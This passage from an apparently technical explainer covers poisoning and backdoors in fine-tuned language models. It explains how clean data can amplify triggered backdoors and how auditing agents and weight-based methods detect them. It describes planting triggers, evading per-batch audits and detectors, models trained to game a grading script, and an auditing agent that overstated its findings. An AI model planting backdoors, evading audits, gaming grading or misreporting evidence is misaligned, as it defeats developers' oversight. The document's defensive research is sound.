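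The persona experiment, which used the old and current bird names, mixed 600 poisoned records with 20,000 clean ones. The measured persona rate is probably too high because the model judge was lenient. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma model's responses that the judge had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained scattered old-fashioned fragments, but these too appeared only for Michael.

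The misalignment experiment is the most worrying for a developer who uses inoculation prompting. Its poisoned records showed an assistant gaming a task's grading, for example by filling a definition with technical terms because the user had promised to count them. Each of these records had a system message stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean records held the model's own answers to other tasks under an ordinary system message. After training on 970 poisoned records, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the grading message, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean records replaced four-fifths of the poisoned ones, leaving 194 poisoned and 776 clean, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time under the ordinary message, so a tester who used only that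 message would have missed the problem.

In the image experiment, the poisoned records were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The researchers tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned. It learned to classify these images as 7 only after the researchers added unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the share of test images classified as 7 to 6.2%.

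The kind of clean data matters in the language models too. When general instruction records replaced the clean number lists, the German rate stayed at 0%, and in the bird experiment these records had almost no effect. An even mix of number lists and general instructions weakened the German backdoor but didn't remove it. In the misalignment experiment, however, the ordinary public dataset Alpaca was enough to raise the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%. A trigger was also necessary. When the researchers removed the names from every record, the German replies disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

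### A regression that reproduces the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. In every poisoned record, the trigger (the name Michael) and the task (continuing a list of numbers) occur together. The data can't show which of them goes with the trait, so the penalty decides. Let *t* be the part of the trait that the fit assigns to the task and *g* the part that it assigns to the trigger. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean records, and the full trait set to 1, the fit minimises

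$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned records, and the second is the error on the clean records, which contain the task without the trait. The number *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The penalties *a* and *c* discourage changes to the model. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. The task fills most of the record and the name is a single word, so tying the trait to the task should take a smaller adjustment than tying it to the name.

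With 10 poisoned records, no clean ones, *a* = 1 and *c* = 9, the penalty is 1 for assigning the whole trait to the task and 9 for assigning it all to the trigger. The best fit assigns most of the trait to the task and a little to the trigger, with *t* = 0.83 and *g* = 0.09. Adding 89 clean records with *q* = 1 raises the task penalty to 90, because assigning the whole trait to the task would be wrong on all 89 of them. The trigger penalty is still 9, so the best fit shifts towards the trigger, with *t* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.50.

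An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no number task, so only *g* affects the answer. It has risen from 0.09 to 0.50 without any change to the poisoned records. In general,

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

The researchers illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, values they chose for the purpose and didn't fit to the experiments. These give:

| Poisoned records | Clean records | Match *q* | Share assigned to the trigger |
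|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The last row reflects a real minimum. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists but began to answer Michael in German at about 500. The formula also explains why unrelated clean data didn't help, and why the German rate peaked at a mixture and fell to zero at both ends.

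The formula gets other results wrong. It predicts that a model can never learn the backdoor from poisoned records alone, but Gemma-3-4b-it, trained only on poisoned lists, showed the backdoor in some answers with 50,000 lists and in all of them with 200,000. It also predicts that more clean data always helps the model learn the backdoor. But each training step uses a batch of records, and the effect weakened once a batch held fewer than one poisoned record on average. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the highest German rate fell from 16% with 50,000 clean lists to at most 2% with 200,000. Dilution protected the model in that case, but a developer who doesn't know the number of poisoned records can't tell how much clean data would be needed.

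### Auditing one batch at a time

A developer who distrusts a supplier might train a small trial model on that supplier's batch alone and ask it some questions. With the 5,000 poisoned lists, the trial model would answer everyone in English and the batch would pass. If another supplier had delivered 100,000 clean lists, the finished model would have the backdoor. Testing each batch separately would miss it, because the model learns the backdoor only from the two batches together. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, clean data made little difference, so a trial on the poisoned records alone would have been a fair test. An auditor can't know in advance which kind of backdoor is in the batch.

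Scores for individual records don't solve this problem. A record's projection score depends only on the record and the original model, so adding clean records doesn't change it. The average score over the dataset moves in the wrong direction. If the poisoned lists averaged 1 and the clean ones 0, adding the clean lists would cut the overall average from 1 to about 0.05, while the German rate rose from 0% to 72%. A full influence function accounts for the rest of the data through *H*, but Kowal and colleagues didn't test theirs on a case like this, and it takes the most compute of these methods.

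Measuring activations in the trial model may reveal more than reading its answers. Clarke and colleagues examined a model that answered nobody in German after training on 100,000 poisoned lists. Its activations had still moved in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces, by 100 units on prompts from Michael and 51 units on prompts from other users. In a model trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units on Michael's prompts. The researchers looked at one model of each kind and already knew to measure the German direction.

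A batch of openly unsafe responses is easier to judge by itself, because a reader can object to them whatever else is in the dataset. Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic effect with 6,000 records of risky financial advice, which caused misalignment on their own, and clean data mostly concealed the harm. Models trained on 1,500 of these records without a trigger gave misaligned answers to 19–25% of general questions, and adding 30,000 ordinary instruction records reduced this to 3–6%. When the bad advice came with a malicious system message and the clean records didn't, the rate was 49–54% with the message and 3–5% without it. An auditor who tests such a batch alone would see the harm more clearly than one who tests the full mixture without the trigger.

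All of this evidence comes from small models and datasets that the researchers built to show the effect. The two language models have 4 and 8 billion parameters, most of the experiments used LoRA, and the trigger was usually the same name. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's parameters instead, it learned the German backdoor in all nine runs but lost it in six as training continued. Nobody has yet shown how often suppliers' data combines this way by accident, or whether the effect occurs in much larger models.

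Even so, an auditor who runs a trial on a suspicious batch has good reason to run it twice, once on the batch alone and once on the batch mixed with the clean data it will join. If that data hasn't arrived yet, the original model can write ordinary answers to similar prompts, which is how the researchers produced most of their clean records. They also suggest standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several suppliers. They haven't tested this as a defence, and it would work only if it covered the feature that acts as the trigger. For example, standardising every template would not stop a model from learning to answer users named Michael in German if the names stayed in the data.

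## Combining the dataset with tests of the trained model

Developers can answer some questions about a dataset only by training a model on it, such as whether insecure code will also make the model give harmful advice. They can do this in a trial fine-tune before anyone uses the model, and they can use the dataset to decide what to test.

### Choosing tests from the data

An auditor with the dataset usually has the trigger somewhere in the prompts and can try every candidate: words with a high lift, endings that many prompts share, unusual system messages. Most candidates will be innocent, but trying them takes little work. Suppose a backdoor fires on only 20% of the requests that contain its trigger, and the model hardly ever misbehaves otherwise. The chance that 20 such requests produce at least one bad answer is

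$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%.$$

Two hundred candidates would therefore take 4,000 responses from the trial model.

Whole records make better tests than single words. The auditor can keep a record's system message, template and closing words and replace only the request. If the model misbehaves, the auditor can remove these elements one at a time to find which ones the misbehavior depends on. Using whole records also tests features that look like metadata, such as dates and formatting instructions.

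The results mean little without comparisons. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (October 2025) published a good example in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. One of their datasets paired a particular system message with harmless answers. The auditor gave harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one, under an ordinary system message and under the one from the data, and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer:

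| Model | Ordinary system message | System message from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 10% | 84% |

The effect of the trigger that training added is the change in the fine-tuned model minus the change in the original:

$$(84 - 10) - (0 - 0) = 74 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The other 10 points are a general loss of refusals, which a tester could have found without the dataset. The original model's row matters because some system messages cause almost any model to answer harmful requests. A tester who tested only the fine-tuned model could mistake such a message for a backdoor.

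A trial is informative only if it resembles the real training run. Because the same file can affect one model and not another, the developer should train the intended model, with the planned learning rate and number of passes through the data. A second trial without the suspicious records can show whether those records cause the behaviour, though it doubles the training cost. If the model is a coding agent, the developer has to run both trials where a harmful command can't reach anything valuable.

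### An agent with the data and both models

Egler and colleagues automated this kind of audit with an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could view records one at a time, request a summary of the whole dataset, query both models side by side, run Python code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to what it found in the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to every request. At the end, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

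The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight reproduced published attacks. The researchers chose attacks whose individual records would pass content moderation. Two used a special system message with harmless answers, two taught the model to read and write in an encoding, and one hid 10 adversarial records among 990 ordinary ones. The other three used insecure code, insecure code behind a trigger, and number lists from a misaligned teacher model. The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a public set of helpful answers), questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

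The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the share of adversarial audits that the risk score identified when the researchers allowed false alarms on 0%, 1% or 5% of the benign audits.

| Tools | Detected at 0% | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
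| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset viewing | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, queries, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

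Querying the models alone was nearly useless because the agent didn't know what to ask. The standard benchmark did better but left out the features that triggered most of the attacks. Viewing the dataset worked better than either, even though the agent had no model to test. Combining the dataset with tests of the model worked best. At the 1% limit, letting the agent adapt the benchmark to the data raised detection from 35.6% to 47.7%.

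The triggered model shows how the dataset can guide tests of the trained model. The agent could see from the records that one conspicuous string accompanied the insecure code, and could then add that string to harmful requests unrelated to programming. In one final report, it concluded that the model ignored its safety training whenever a prompt began with the string. The agent could not have established this from the dataset alone, because the responses in it contained only code. The model received some of the highest average risk scores in the study. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's own training data included descriptions of such backdoors, so the agent may be less likely to notice a trigger that doesn't resemble the famous examples as closely.

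### Why extra tools sometimes lowered detection

Adding summaries to the adapted benchmark cut detection at the 1% false-alarm limit from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. Neither tool can have changed the agent's understanding that much. With 100 benign audits per set of tools, the limit allows only one false alarm, so one or two benign audits with very high scores can determine the detection rate.

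With all tools, the limit corresponded to a risk score of 9. About 90 of the 160 adversarial audits and one benign audit reached that score. Raising the threshold to exclude the benign audit would have lowered detection to 6.2%. Without Python, more than one benign audit probably scored 9 or above, which would have required a higher threshold that also excluded most of the attacks. At the 5% limit, where a few such audits matter less, detection was 59.5% and 60.1% with the two sets of tools. Python helped the agent encode and decode text, but the agent also used it to pick random line numbers and write its thoughts as comments.

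An agent that can tailor its tests finds more weaknesses in every model, including the benign ones. The model trained on Alpaca, for example, answered a lightly disguised harmful request that the original model had recognised and refused. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that ordinary instruction data weakens refusals. The agent had therefore found a real fault, but it counted as a false alarm in the study whenever the score was high enough.

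Other benign models raised false alarms for both good and bad reasons. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The agent flagged the teaching examples because they contained exploitable code. It also gave the protein model high scores because it classified the data as teaching false medical information. A developer auditing its own model would want to know about the lost refusals whatever their cause. But a fine-tuning company that wants to block only dishonest customers has to determine whether the damage was intended, and it can't do that by testing the model alone.

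Auditing the same benign model 20 times is also less informative than auditing 20 different ones, because an agent that misunderstands the protein data once may do so repeatedly. The measured false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on which five datasets were chosen, and a company with thousands of customers could see a very different rate.

As with individual records, most flags would be false alarms even if the true false-positive rate were 1%, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are adversarial. At 56.2% detection, the agent would flag about 6 of them along with 100 benign jobs, so roughly one flag in 19 would be correct. A reviewer could still read all 106 audit reports, each of which would list the records and tests behind its score.

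### Attacks that stayed hard to find

With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on the number lists from the misaligned teacher. When it gave the model trained on these lists a high score, this was often because it suspected the instruction to reply only with numbers and then got harmful answers to requests in the same style.

In one report on that model, the agent drew a conclusion that its evidence did not support. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.33% of the benchmark requests and the original model to 5.33%, so training had not made the model worse on this measure. The agent still described a vulnerability caused by training and gave a risk score of 6. A reviewer should check whether an agent's conclusion follows from its comparison with the original model.

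The 10 adversarial records among 1,000 were hard to find because an agent that views 20 records at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. Summaries solved this problem. A second, cheaper model read the file in blocks of 100 records and copied out the suspicious ones in full so that the agent could use them in tests. Of the two encodings, the agent had more trouble with the one that hides a message in ordinary-looking English, because it had to follow the order of many words to decode the message. The other encoding only replaced letters.

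Some good audits also counted as misses because of the threshold. In one audit of the model trained on insecure code, the agent identified several kinds of security flaw, noted that the original model had written secure code for the same tasks, and gave a score of 8. The threshold was 9, so this counted as a failure to detect the attack, even though a developer who read the report would have learned what was wrong with the data.

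Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try data that the auditing agent can't understand or that distracts it. The researchers failed to distract the agent themselves, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed. Because an attacker may have written some of the text the agent reads, the developer should treat anything in the dataset that addresses the auditor as a finding.

### Repeated audits and later agents

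An average audit with the dataset and queries cost about $1 and took several minutes, compared with $120 for an average fine-tune, so a developer can afford to repeat it. In one experiment, the researchers ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. With only the dataset and queries, this method detected 49.4% of the adversarial jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent. Ten audits cover more of the data, and an unusually high or low score from one of them affects the result less.

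The choice of model mattered less than the choice of tools. With the dataset and queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at the 1% limit and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Both models are old by late 2026. A current model would probably understand more of the attacks but also find more faults in benign models, so the false-positive rate needs measuring again with each new agent.

Several groups have developed auditing agents further in 2026. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, on which an investigator agent can try out different tools. Of 13 sets of tools, the most effective used a second model to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Tools that examine a model's internal values helped mainly with the easier cases. *AuditBench* also describes a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces accurate evidence but the agent ignores it,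 loses it among irrelevant results or fails to turn it into a correct hypothesis. Developers should therefore measure what an agent concludes with a new tool, as well as what the tool can detect. All 56 models were narrowly fine-tuned on a chosen behaviour, which may make them easier to audit than models whose faults arose less directly.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested auditing by a person working with an agent. The pair identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign models. But the three models weren't trained to conceal the sabotage, so the result doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only after a trigger.

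Another approach is to have the fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The researchers tried it on nine models that had learned to answer encoded harmful requests, although the adapter's training had included no encoded text. The models named the behaviour in 7% to 28% of their answers, and a summarising step then condensed many answers into five guesses. These rates are too low to rely on a single answer, but an auditor can ask the model hundreds of questions.

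A specialised detector can do much better on the attack it was built for. A summary from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, describes probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes detected fine-tuning on encoded text with over 99% accuracy, including encodings that were not in their training data. A developer could run such a probe alongside a general agent, which would still have to look for other attacks.

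*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a suspect model by fine-tuning it a little further and treating how quickly it learns a behaviour as a sign of whether the behaviour is already there. The researchers found that the result depends critically on how many parameters they train. They regard agents as a complement to good auditing tools, which fits the large differences between tools in Egler and colleagues' results.

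### Audits without the training data

Four studies from 2026 show how much harder the search becomes without the dataset. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues assumed that the auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

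That search takes about 3.6 million responses per model, and a real auditor could not set it up the same way, because the researchers put the known trigger on the list and inserted every token at the position used in training. Automatic searches that built up a prompt step by step never found the trigger. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that overcome a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Such inputs also make the ranking unreliable. In one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. Also measuring how strongly each token suppresses the parameters behind the normal behaviour removed most of these false positives and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

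Some backdoors are triggered by a type of task rather than a specific word. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) looked for models that insert a chosen name or sentence whenever they do a certain task, such as writing a short verse. Their auditor can query the original and fine-tuned models and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but it doesn't have the fine-tuning data or the models' parameters. It compares the two models on 141 candidate tasks and selects the three on which their probabilities differ most. It then collects 90 responses from each model on each selected task. If a phrase that the original model never used appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the auditor reports a backdoor.

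The method identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models. The selection step is essential, because running the phrase search on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The method also needs the poisoned task to be on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An auditor with the dataset could take the list of tasks from the file. Ordinary training on many tasks can also push the poisoned task out of the top three. With 40 or 100 harmless tasks in the training data instead of 20, the method identified the correct task for at most 2 of 12 models, though selecting ten tasks instead of three brought this back to 8.

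It is even possible to look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, needs the suspect's parameters, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method calculates *σ*(*k*), the amount by which fine-tuning changed the early layers' reaction to that token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each with its own mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) among the clean models:

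$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Suppose one token has a change of 5, and the clean models average 4.8 for it with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token has a change of only 2, but the clean models average 0.5 for it with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its *z* is 15 and it becomes the leading candidate.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was part of the trigger phrase. The models were small, with fewer than 500 million parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task from data in which an eighth of the records contained the trigger. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after later training had destroyed the backdoor. A high score is therefore evidence that the model learned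 to detect a word, but the auditor still has to test what the word does.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, reached the same conclusion with a different approach. Their methods require the parameters of both models but no clean fine-tunes, and translate the differences between the models into ranked lists of words. For a model that brings up whales after a trigger, a good list has "whale" near the top. The best method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all built on one model with 4 billion parameters. Computing this score requires knowing the right word beforehand, so it can compare methods but can't detect backdoors. An auditor would have to read the lists and recognise what was odd. The researchers also tried two kinds of evasion, and each method failed against at least one of them.

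For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. An auditor who had only the parameters might therefore conclude that both models were backdoored. A developer who has run a trial fine-tune has the model from before and after fine-tuning as well as the dataset, and can search the dataset for any word these methods produce. The word would appear beside ordinary answers in the control's data, but beside unsafe ones in the data for a content-based backdoor.
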